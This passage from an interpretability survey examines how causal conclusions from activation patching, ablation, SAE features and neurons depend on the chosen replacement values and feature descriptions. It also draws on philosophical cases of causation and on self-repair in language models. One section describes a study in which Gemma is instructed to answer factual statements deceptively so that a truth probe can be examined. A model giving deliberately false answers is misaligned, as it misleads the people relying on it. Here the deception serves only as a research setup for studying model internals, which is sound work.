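The last row of the table, which the paper doesn't discuss, shows a related problem with averages. The network doesn't classify the average as A, even though it lies between two natural members of class A. So mean ablation doesn't guarantee a normal response, even though it avoids extreme values.

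Guo and colleagues use a warning sign that is easier to check. In their idealized theory S can't exceed 1, so they exclude any intervention that scores higher. On a task that requires copying an earlier pattern, swapping the first MLP's output scored above 1, and in one prompt the correct word fell from first place to 3,408th. But a score below 1 is only weak evidence that the activation was normal, because an abnormal activation can also have a small effect.

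### How well the remedy works

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the divergence between patched and natural activations while DAS learns its alignment map. They add a penalty that pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural activations that have the variable values the patch is supposed to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy.

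They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions representing the algorithm's variables. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Accuracy was above 99 percent with both. The maps also worked better on groups of classes not used in training. Across these tests, the distance during training accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

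This is good evidence that staying close to natural activations helps a map generalize, at least in simple settings. It is weaker evidence that the penalty removes hidden pathways, and Grant and colleagues say the penalty only reduces the risk. They have no general method for identifying harmful divergence. Using averages as targets is another weakness. In the small network above, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as A.

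### Can an unnatural activation be a state of the same component?

One view is that a causal test can use a replacement value that no input produces. Lewis's test already allows alternatives that no ordinary weather could produce, such as a barometer needle kept still by a tiny violation of the laws of nature. Later layers respond to any vector they receive, so their response to one that no input produces is well defined. Excluding activation states that no input produces would also rule out most patching. Even when the patched activation comes from a real input, the rest of the network is processing a different one, and there may be no input that produces the combination.

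The other answer is that a counterpart must resemble the original in relevant respects, as Kaiserman requires for events. One such respect is which later computations the component takes part in. A replacement value that works by activating an otherwise silent unit is a possible state of the site, but it has little in common with anything the component normally does.

The first answer is enough for claims about control, such as that adding a certain vector makes the network output A. The second answer is better for claims about how the network normally recognizes A, but requiring that some input produce the vector is too strict. The second patched B fails that test, yet it gets the same response as a natural A. Checking which later units the replacement activates is more useful, and Grant and colleagues suggest such an audit as a safeguard.

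### Errors and different questions

Two experiments contradict each other only if they report different effects for the same input, replacement value and output measure. The results for subjects and relations don't contradict each other, and neither do Llama's results for symbol and content swaps, because each correctly describes the effect of a different replacement value. Zero and mean ablation can likewise give different but correct results for a component with a large average contribution, since only zero ablation removes that contribution.

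Leaving the replacement value out of a conclusion can lead to errors. If patching in a component's activation from a matched prompt has no effect, this supports the claim that the component doesn't respond to the difference between the two prompts, but not that the component is irrelevant. The invented component that adds 7 on both prompts would show no effect under this patch, even though it contributes to the computation. A patch can also work through a unit that is normally silent, and inferring the network's normal mechanism from such a patch is an error even if the measured effect is accurate.

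Other disagreements come from measurement error. In π0.5, the second robot model that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, gradient-based estimates correlated at only 0.089 with the effects of actual patching. For reversed directions, the estimates in several layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while actual patching had a clearly negative effect. Both methods were supposed to measure the effect of the same replacement, so the estimates were wrong.

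## Experiments that change the feature description in language models

Researchers can test how much a causal claim depends on how the component is described by changing only how they divide the activation into features, while keeping the network, site, inputs and kind of intervention the same. Experiments on language models rarely keep everything else the same. Switching from a direction to a set of features usually also changes how far an edit moves the activation and what it holds fixed, and one group fine-tuned the network to suit its features. Different results under two descriptions can therefore have causes other than the change in description.

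### Sixteen features in place of one direction

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a direction that affects a model's answers and redescribed it as a set of SAE features. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and studied the layer-20 residual stream at the last token before its answer of "True" or "False". A linear probe there reads out the dot product of the activation h with a vector w. This reading separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

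An SAE with 16,384 features describes the same activation. Ignoring the SAE's error and a constant, the probe's reading becomes

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

where fᵢ is a feature's strength and dᵢ its direction. A feature can therefore contribute a lot to the reading because it points along w or because it is very active. Tiwari and colleagues compared several sets of 16 features:

- the features closest to the probe's direction, whether or not they were active;
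- the features whose strength had the most influence on the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", as estimated from gradients;
- features that ranked high on both of these lists, which they call "shared";
- the features that a trained mask selected for their contribution to the reading, taking strength into account;
- random features.

They subtracted each set's contribution from the activation, leaving the SAE's error in place, and counted how many answers flipped. They removed the whole direction by projecting it out, which sets the reading to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged.

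| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole direction | 18.1% | 100%, by construction |
| 16 features from the mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| 16 features closest to the direction | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% | 0.2% |

(The figures come from two comparisons. The features closest to the direction flipped 6.8 percent of answers in one and 6.1 percent in the other.)

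A feature's closeness to the direction is a poor predictor of its effect. The 16 closest features made up 13.9 percent of the activation's length and the shared features only 5.7 percent, yet removing the shared features flipped about twice as many answers, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. The random features are a weaker control, because an SAE leaves most features at zero on any one input, so subtracting 16 random ones usually removes almost nothing.

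It is less clear why the shared features work so well. Tiwari and colleagues suggest the reason is that features on both lists are active as well as aligned. But neither list measures activity, and the gradient ranking correlates at only 0.07 with how active a feature is. The shared features also contribute less to the activation's length than the closest ones do.

### Do the features carry the direction's effect?

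Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the shared features recover two-thirds of the direction's effect, and that the SAE localizes the effect to those features. The flip rates do have that ratio, but they come from two different edits.

Suppose that a feature's direction and the probe's direction are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.1. For each unit of the feature's strength, subtracting the feature moves the activation by 0.1 along the probe's direction and by 0.995 perpendicular to it. Projecting out the probe's direction causes no perpendicular movement. Subtracting the shared features changed the probe's reading by only about 5 percent but flipped two-thirds as many answers as removing the reading completely. Most of their effect therefore probably comes from the parts of their directions perpendicular to the probe's.

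The two-thirds figure also depends on the number of features. In another test, removing 54 shared features flipped 26.9 percent of answers, compared with 18.1 percent for removing the whole direction. The rate peaked at 31 percent with 96 features and fell to 10 percent with all 126. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the fall to lower-ranked features that push the answer the other way. Removing the shared features can therefore have anywhere from about half to 170 percent of the effect of removing the direction, depending on how many are removed.

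Removing the mask's 16 features flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction did, yet only three of them are among the 16 closest to that direction. Removing the shared features also flipped many answers. But neither result identifies a unique decomposition of the direction into features.

The claim that something at this site affects the model's choice between "True" and "False" survives the redescription. Calling the shared features "truth" features is riskier. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model's accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The imbalance is partly due to the model originally answering "True" to 710 of the statements, but 12 percent of those answers flipped, compared with only 4 percent of the "False" ones. The features seem to make the model more likely to answer "True",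 whether or not that is correct.

The choice of probe can change the list of features before any intervention. Tiwari and colleagues also trained probes by logistic regression, with and without a penalty on large weights. All of them classified the training statements with at least 98 percent accuracy. But of the 30 features that mattered most to the unpenalized probe, 23 remained on the list with a weak penalty, 18 with a stronger one and 4 with the strongest. For their main experiments, Tiwari and colleagues used a probe that has no penalty strength to choose. This makes their list reproducible, but other lists could also be reasonable.

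The main comparison covers one model, one layer and one SAE. The ranking of the sets held across five random samples. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, 28 shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and 28 closely aligned features outside the shared set flipped 8.5 percent. The difference is in the same direction as before but smaller.

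### A benchmark for finding variables

*MIB* compares descriptions more systematically. It specifies an algorithm, the sites to search and the pairs of prompts. It then uses interchange-intervention accuracy to score how well the parts of each description can substitute for one of the algorithm's variables.

For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose a base question has options A to D, with the right answer fourth, and a source question has options Q to T, with the right answer second. The model should answer B if a patch transfers the position, and R if it transfers the letter. Patching the whole activation produces only one answer, so it can't match both predictions.

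*MIB* tests four other descriptions. Distributed alignment search uses the algorithm's predictions to learn a subspace for the variable. The other three start from a fixed set of neurons, SAE features or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and a learned mask selects which ones to patch. The next table gives the main results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

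| Variable | Learned subspace | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice: letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Simple multiple choice: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Science questions: letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Science questions: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| A city's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
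| A city's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| A city's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Addition: whether to carry a one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Averaged over layers, the order in every row is learned subspace, neurons, SAE features, then whole activation. The order is the same in Gemma-2-2B for every variable except the carry, apart from one tie. Principal components did no better than neurons overall.

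The claim that some layer of Llama carries the answer's letter hardly depends on the description, since every description reaches at least 94 percent in its best layer. The claim that a separate part of the activation carries the answer's position depends on it much more. SAE features reach 65 or 67 percent in the best layer, while a learned subspace reaches 91 or 84 percent, so a researcher who had tried only SAE features might have doubted that the position variable exists.

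On the two multiple-choice tasks, SAE features score lower than the whole activation in the best layer. The SAE's reconstruction error may be part of the reason, because a mask that selects every feature still leaves the base prompt's error in place.

Distributed alignment search, in the first column, has an advantage beyond the change in description, because it can build whatever directions score best, while the masks can only select from a list of features made without the algorithm in mind. *MIB* therefore treats its score as a target for methods that find features without using the algorithm as a guide. Later tests of the carry variable in Llama also showed that a high score is not enough to establish that the model uses a variable.

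*MIB*'s test on sentences with two names gives less reason to prefer one description. The researchers patched four attention heads in GPT-2 Small and measured the squared error between the logit difference the algorithm predicts and the one the model produces, so lower is better. For the position of the repeated name, the error was 2.20 with a learned subspace, 2.22 with selected neurons and 2.45 with whole heads. For the name itself, the errors were 2.08, 2.35 and 2.82. Even whole heads separate these two variables to some extent, because different heads carry them.

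### Changing one feature without disturbing others

When features overlap, changing one can also change how later layers respond to others. Miller and colleagues tested whether reducing the overlap makes interventions more selective. They started with an SAE with 65,536 features, of which 20 can be active at a time, and trained it further with a penalty on overlapping directions. They then inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. They repeated the procedure with no penalty and with three penalty strengths.

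In each version, they found 12 features that stood for male first names. In 30 math word problems, they turned off the feature for the name in the problem and added the feature for another name, testing 3,960 combinations in all. The new name appeared in the model's solution 62.2 percent of the time without the penalty and 74.9 percent of the time with the strictest penalty. The model solved the problems about equally well in both cases.

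The side effects did not shrink steadily with the penalty:

| Penalty | Share of the original solution preserved | Change in the features used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| Weak | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| Medium | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| Strict | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The first measure is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both solutions, with gaps allowed, as a share of the original's length. The second compares how often the model used each feature in the two solutions, and is zero if nothing changed. Although the overlap between features fell with each increase in the penalty, the weak and medium penalties did worse than no penalty. The strict penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures.

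Some features must overlap in an SAE of this size, because an activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries and so at most 2,304 features can be perpendicular to one another. Miller and colleagues use a theorem called a Welch bound, which implies that a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 27 on average. Each overlap can be as small as 0.02, but the effects accumulate in the linear model behind their theory because every feature responds to every change. In the actual SAE, only 20 features can be active at once, which probably prevents most of these small overlaps from having any effect.

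The experiment also changes more than the description, because each SAE comes with its own fine-tuned version of Gemma and the 12 name features are different in each. The result is therefore good evidence that researchers can train a model to respond more selectively to changes in its features, but weak evidence that nearly orthogonal features best describe the original model. The arithmetic was also easy to leave undisturbed, because the name feature is not one of the causes of the right answer. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a character's name has no influence on that answer.

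In one example, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" in a problem about writing letters with a feature automatically labeled "Aquarium capacity or fish population size", based on the texts that activate it. The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer. The label correctly describes when the feature is active, but a researcher would be unlikely to predict from it that the model would write about Aquaman.

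### Unstable features and unstable effects

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds often learn substantially different features. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in the same year that a second SAE could rebuild the features of a first from a smaller set of features, so an SAE feature is not necessarily the smallest unit. Miller and colleagues cite both results.

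The settings of an SAE also matter. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, on artificial data with 128 known features, one type of SAE recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4 percent when it could use 50. Recovery can't be measured this way on language models, because nobody knows their true features.

Such differences can affect causal claims about single features. Suppose that one SAE has a feature for cities that is active on "Paris". In another, a feature for Paris carries the information that Paris is a city, and the general city feature stays at zero. Researchers call this absorption. Ablating the city feature in the second SAE changes nothing on this input, but this does not show that the model makes no use of the fact that Paris is a city.

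It doesn't follow that effects are unstable whenever features are. If a researcher removes a set of features S from one SAE or a set T from another, and leaves the SAE's error in place each time, the two edits are identical on a given input whenever

Σ_{i∈S} fᵢ dᵢ = Σ_{j∈T} gⱼ uⱼ

where gⱼ and uⱼ are the strengths and directions in the second SAE. In words: both sets contribute the same vector to the activation. The individual features need not match.

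The worked calculation used the activation (3, 1) and the output y = h1 − h2. One SAE might describe this activation as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and another as a single feature with direction (3, 1) and strength 1. The two descriptions have no feature in common, but removing all the features in either one leaves (0, 0) and changes y by −2. A claim about the effect of the whole set therefore holds under both SAEs, but the claim that (1, 0) contributed more than (0, 1) has no equivalent in the second.

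The effect of ablating a feature can also change when the feature's direction stays the same. In the worked calculation, ablating the direction (1, 0) changed y by −3 when its partner was (0, 1) and by −2 when its partner was (1, 1). If one SAE contained the first pair and another contained the second, matching features by the angle between their directions would classify (1, 0) as perfectly stable.

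Researchers therefore have to compare effects as well as features to find out whether causal rankings depend on the SAE. They could train several SAEs at one site, select features from each by the same rule, and ablate the selected sets on the same prompts. In the truth-probe experiment, for example, a new SAE could change the 12.1 percent for the shared features but not the 18.1 percent for the whole direction, because removing the direction doesn't involve an SAE.

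Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature's reappearance in several SAEs is also not enough to establish what it means. Some standard interpretability scores for SAE features are similar for trained models and models with random weights. A feature could therefore be reproducible and easy to label without reflecting anything the model learned.

### The case for neurons

One response to these difficulties is to return to neurons, which are part of the network and don't change when researchers retrain their tools. The recent arguments for returning to neurons are about MLP neurons, the units in an MLP's hidden layer. *MIB* uses "neuron" more broadly, and most of its neurons are entries of the residual stream. Its results therefore aren't evidence for or against using MLP neurons.

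MLP neurons differ from other directions in activation space because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1) and the function is ReLU, which outputs (1, 0). In terms of the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the inputs have strengths of 0 and 1, and the outputs have strengths of 0.5 and 0.5. Applying ReLU to the input strengths would leave them unchanged, so it does not give the correct output. Calculating either output strength requires both input strengths. The neuron description is simpler here because each neuron's output depends only on its own input. The entries of the residual stream have no such advantage, since attention heads and MLPs update it by adding vectors.

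Each MLP neuron also has a fixed output vector, which the network multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. So a researcher can describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by what it adds.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing of unrelated concepts in a neuron to recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role gradually extends to related cases during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

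The estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it varies with how weak an activation researchers include and whether they group closely related meanings together. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but thezvi warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a better comparison, using the same network for both figures. The 1.7 percent referred to GPT-2 XL, and in a random sample of 500 neurons from that model, Cammarata now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70 percent, though the criteria and tools still differ.

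Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. This dispute is partly about labels, but it also affects what researchers can infer from an ablation. If a neuron has two unrelated jobs, a drop in performance after ablating it may not show which one the model needed.

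### Interventions on neurons

A neuron can have one intelligible function without having much effect on the model's output, so the estimate of 90 percent doesn't establish that neurons are good units for causal claims. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. They found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile of its activations or below the 3rd.

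This makes zero ablation easier to defend for such neurons, because they usually contribute close to zero and ablation mainly removes their rare strong activations. The same is true of SAE features. Arora and colleagues found the two about equally sparse, so sparsity alone doesn't favor either description. They used this finding to trace causal circuits directly in terms of neurons.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions capture what a neuron contributes. They ablated a neuron, then used its description to simulate its strong activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could repair. This is better evidence for a description than how well it fits examples of when the neuron is active, because a wrong description would produce activations on the wrong tokens and repair little.

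At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, likewise tested their claims by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They focused on what a neuron adds, not only on what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't include the name.

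In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this result doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. If this holds generally, some claims about what a neuron contributes would survive a change of site as well as a change of label.

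Shone and Dunlap also found that a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, the claim that a particular neuron is responsible for a fact will often be false, while a claim about a group of neurons may be true. Dividing the activation into neurons therefore doesn't determine how many of them a causal claim should cover.

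Successful steering doesn't settle the choice of description either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do. Success in steering with neurons is therefore no reason to think the trained directions are wrong, or vice versa.

Nanda also worries that neurons might act differently in combination, even if most of them have one clear meaning. In the example Hindustan Times reports, a neuron that detects pointed objects might have a quite different role when a neuron that represents socks is also active. Ablating each neuron on ordinary prompts could accurately measure its usual effect and still miss what the two do together.

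## Causal chains and backup causes

Testing components one at a time can mislead even when each has a single clear function. One component may affect a second, and the second may affect the output, even though the first has no effect on the output. Or a component may be solely responsible for the output on a given input, yet ablating it changes nothing because a backup takes over. Philosophers have used both kinds of case against Lewis's simple theory of causation, and Mueller argues that researchers should expect both in neural networks. Describing the middle component better resolves some of the puzzles about chains, but dealing with backups mostly requires different experiments.

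### Broken chains

Counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. If C depends on B and B depends on A, C may still not depend on A. Mueller illustrates this with the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have lived without ducking. But the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved, so the survival does not depend on the boulder.

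Often they do, as when one billiard ball hits a second, which sinks a third. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave conditions that are sufficient for this. If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A whenever

- for each value that B can take, some value of A would produce it, and
- every causal path from A to C runs through B.

The boulder fails the path condition, because it threatens the hiker directly as well as causing the ducking.

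Mueller thinks networks will rarely meet either condition. Many neurons determine the value of B, so A alone can rarely produce every value B can take, and information can usually bypass any single neuron by many routes. Mueller makes an exception for a layer's entire residual vector, since all information must pass through it.

This matters for finding circuits because most methods keep only components that change the output. Marks and colleagues had used such a method to study how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller reran the method with this feature's activation as the target instead of the difference between two logits. The new circuit had features in the first layer that detect particular numbers,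 then features for lists of numbers in any order, then features for increasing sequences. A second path led from features for commas in general to features for commas inside lists of numbers.

The two circuits are compatible, since they explain different effects. The missing features don't prove that transitivity failed, because the method drops components whose effects fall below a threshold, and the number detectors may have had a small effect on the output. The new target also brought in features for citations in one particular format, which may reflect the sample of text more than counting. Mueller accepts this drawback and recommends reading each connection in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it joins.

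### One middle event, two descriptions

In an example from the philosopher L. A. Paul, Suzy breaks her right wrist while skiing. The next day she writes a philosophy paper with her left hand, and a journal publishes it. The accident caused her to write the paper left-handed, and writing the paper caused its publication, but the accident did not cause the publication.

McDonnell replies that the middle event, the writing of the paper, has different counterparts in the two steps. In the step from the accident to the writing, all the counterparts are cases of writing left-handed, because Suzy would have written the paper anyway and the accident affected only how she wrote it. In the step from the writing to the publication, writing with either hand would be enough. No single description of the writing makes both steps true, so the steps don't form a causal chain.

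An invented network with three nodes has the same structure. Node A has the value 1 and feeds a middle site whose activation is (b1, b2). b1 copies A, while b2 comes from another part of the input and is also 1. The output is y = b2.

| Set to zero | Middle activation | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | 1 |
| A | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole middle activation | (0, 0) | 0 |
| b1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| b2 | (1, 0) | 0 |

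A researcher who treats the middle site as one component finds that A changes it and that it changes the output, yet A has no effect on the output. Tracking the site's two entries separately explains this, because A changes only b1, which corresponds to the left-handedness, while the output depends only on b2, which corresponds to the writing.

The example also shows that a bottleneck does not guarantee transitivity. All of A's effects pass through the middle site, but A cannot change b2, so Halpern's condition on the values of B fails. Mueller's exception for the residual vector therefore needs this condition too. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) finds that causation, as it defines it, is transitive whenever the intermediate node is the only connection between the two ends. Being the only connection is enough for a node with only two values, because it can change in only one way, but a vector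 can change in one respect while its effect depends on another.

Some ways of dividing the middle site don't remove the failure. If the site is described by its strengths along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the activation (1, 1) has strengths 1 and 0. Ablating A gives (0, 1), which has strengths 0.5 and −0.5. A therefore affects both strengths, and y depends on both because it equals the first minus the second. The two changes cancel, so A still has no effect on y, and this description contains two broken chains where the neuron description has none. A description removes the failure only if it separates what A changes from what the output uses.

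McDonnell's thesis acknowledges a related difficulty. Suppose that potassium salts turn a flame purple, and the flame ignites something nearby. If we insist that the flame is essentially purple and essentially a flame in both steps, the salts seem to have caused the ignition. McDonnell's solution is to require transitivity only of proportional causes, which are specific enough to produce the effect but contain no unnecessary detail. On this view, it is still true that the purple flame caused the ignition, but that claim can't serve as a link in a causal chain. In the network, b2 is a proportional cause of the output, unlike the whole activation.

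### The hiker's chain

The hiker's case is different. Let A be the boulder, let B copy A to represent the ducking, and let the output be

y = 1 − ReLU(A − B)

where 1 means that the hiker lives. Normally A and B are both 1, so y = 1. Ablating B alone gives y = 0. Ablating A also sets B to 0, so y stays at 1. B is a single number, and the same change in B that the boulder produces is the one that protects the hiker. There are no features to separate.

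McDonnell finds no shift of description in a case with this structure. Suzy sees a bomb under a bench, runs away and is in good health the next day. McDonnell accepts that the bomb caused Suzy's good health, since she could not have seen a bomb that wasn't there. In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul likewise distinguish Paul's wrist case from cases in which an event creates a threat and also sets off whatever cancels it. They report Hall's argument that dividing events into aspects, as Paul does, leaves the hardest cases unsolved.

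We could remove the broken chain in the hiker example by widening the site to include A's direct route as well as B. Ablating A then moves the activation from (1, 1) to (0, 0), but the output depends only on A − B, which stays at 0. This changes the site as well as its description, and ducking is no longer a separate component. With the wider site, we can explain why the boulder made no difference to survival, but we can't state the true claim that ducking saved the hiker.

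If McDonnell is right, the boulder is a cause of the survival, even though the survival would have happened without it. Researchers studying a network would find such a claim hard to use, because they want causal claims to predict the results of interventions. Giving up transitivity also creates a problem because, as *Causes and Explanations* (2013) points out, Lewis relied on it to deal with backup causes.

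### Suzy's rock and Billy's rock

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the empty frame. Suzy's throw caused the window to break, but the window would have broken without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. If both rocks had hit at the same moment, and either would have been enough, they would call it overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that a test that changes one candidate cause at a time fails in both cases, because changing either one leaves the outcome the same.

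McDonnell proposes describing the effect more narrowly. If Billy's rock arrived half a second after Suzy's, we can treat the breaking as an event that had to happen within that half second. That event would not have occurred without Suzy's throw, so her throw passes the test. Billy's throw fails because the event would have occurred without it.

Lewis rejected defining effects narrowly, as in the case of the doctor who delays a death, because it gives them too many causes. Here, a dog barking several streets away makes the glass vibrate slightly, so exactly how the glass breaks depends on the bark.

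McDonnell narrows the effect only as far as needed to separate Suzy from Billy. At that level, the bark makes far too small a difference to count. If the rocks had arrived a trillionth of a second apart, the bark might count, and McDonnell accepts this because the bark would then matter as much as Suzy's throw did.

*Causes and Explanations* considers another narrow description, this time of a bottle instead of the window. The bottle can be intact, shattered by Suzy's rock, or shattered by Billy's. This description gives the right answer, but it "borders on cheating", because we have to know which rock shattered the bottle before we can assign the value.

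### Networks that compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's direct and total effects on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what a layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held at their original values. The total effect is how far that logit moves when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

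For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the drop in the logit. The model had never been trained with randomly disabled components, so such training can't explain its robustness.

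McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to separate the responses. In both, an input u sets x = u, and the output is y = x + f. In the erasure model, f = −x. In the self-repair model, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u otherwise. With u = 4:

| Set to zero | y with erasure | y with self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 |
| x | 0 | 4 |
| f | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ablating x changes nothing in either model, so the total effect of x is zero in both, but for different reasons. With erasure, x affects the output by two routes that cancel, as in the boulder example. With self-repair, x is the actual cause, like Suzy's rock, and f is the backup, like Billy's. We can distinguish the two models only by the other ablations.

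Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to individual attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the logit rose after an ablation.

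Part of this repair comes from normalization rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its final activation by a measure of that activation's size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

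### Backups or counterweights?

More recent work suggests that much of what looks like a backup is closer to erasure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these core neurons by degrees, from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to their value on a matching statement of the opposite kind (λ = −1). Within this range, a later unit's contribution E to the verdict was close to a straight line:

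E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values with a typical error of 9 percent of a unit's range.

Ahmad and colleagues call units with negative slopes counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the correct verdict by 2.1 in the undisturbed model, but supported it by 3.9 after they had weakened the core's signal and pushed it past reversal. On this account, an ablation releases an opposing force that was already present rather than activating a substitute. Zero, mean and resampling ablation move the core by different and uncontrolled amounts, so they release different amounts of that force.

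This fits the units that oppose the verdict at the start, but a negative slope alone doesn't rule out a backup. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the undisturbed model and 1 when the core is neutral, as a gradual substitute would. Ahmad and colleagues report that some of their units were inert at first. They also found that rescaling explains at most 4.5 percent of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. But they tested only one task, and the gap may reflect the different task and intervention.

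Both mechanisms can operate in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup response grew with each removal, while heads that suppress copied words almost stopped suppressing them. But when the paper only blocked the retrieval heads' output from directly reaching selected backup heads, those heads didn't compensate, so their response must depend on something besides the loss of this direct input. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

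### Narrower measures and joint ablation

For a true backup, suppose that head M adds 4 to the right answer's logit. A later head, B, adds nothing while M is active but adds 3 when M is missing. On a corrupted prompt, neither head has anything to contribute. (The numbers are invented, and the total logit is just the sum of the two.)

| Test | Change in logit for M | Change in logit for B |
|---|---|---|
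| Ablate the head alone | −1 | 0 |
| Ablate it when the other is already gone | −4 | −3 |
| Restore its clean value in the corrupted run | +4 | 0 |

If the model answers correctly whenever the logit is above 2, ablating M leaves the answer unchanged. Describing the effect more narrowly, as the exact logit, reveals M's contribution, because the logit falls from 4 to 3. This works only because B is an imperfect substitute for M. If B added 4, ablating M would leave even the exact logit unchanged.

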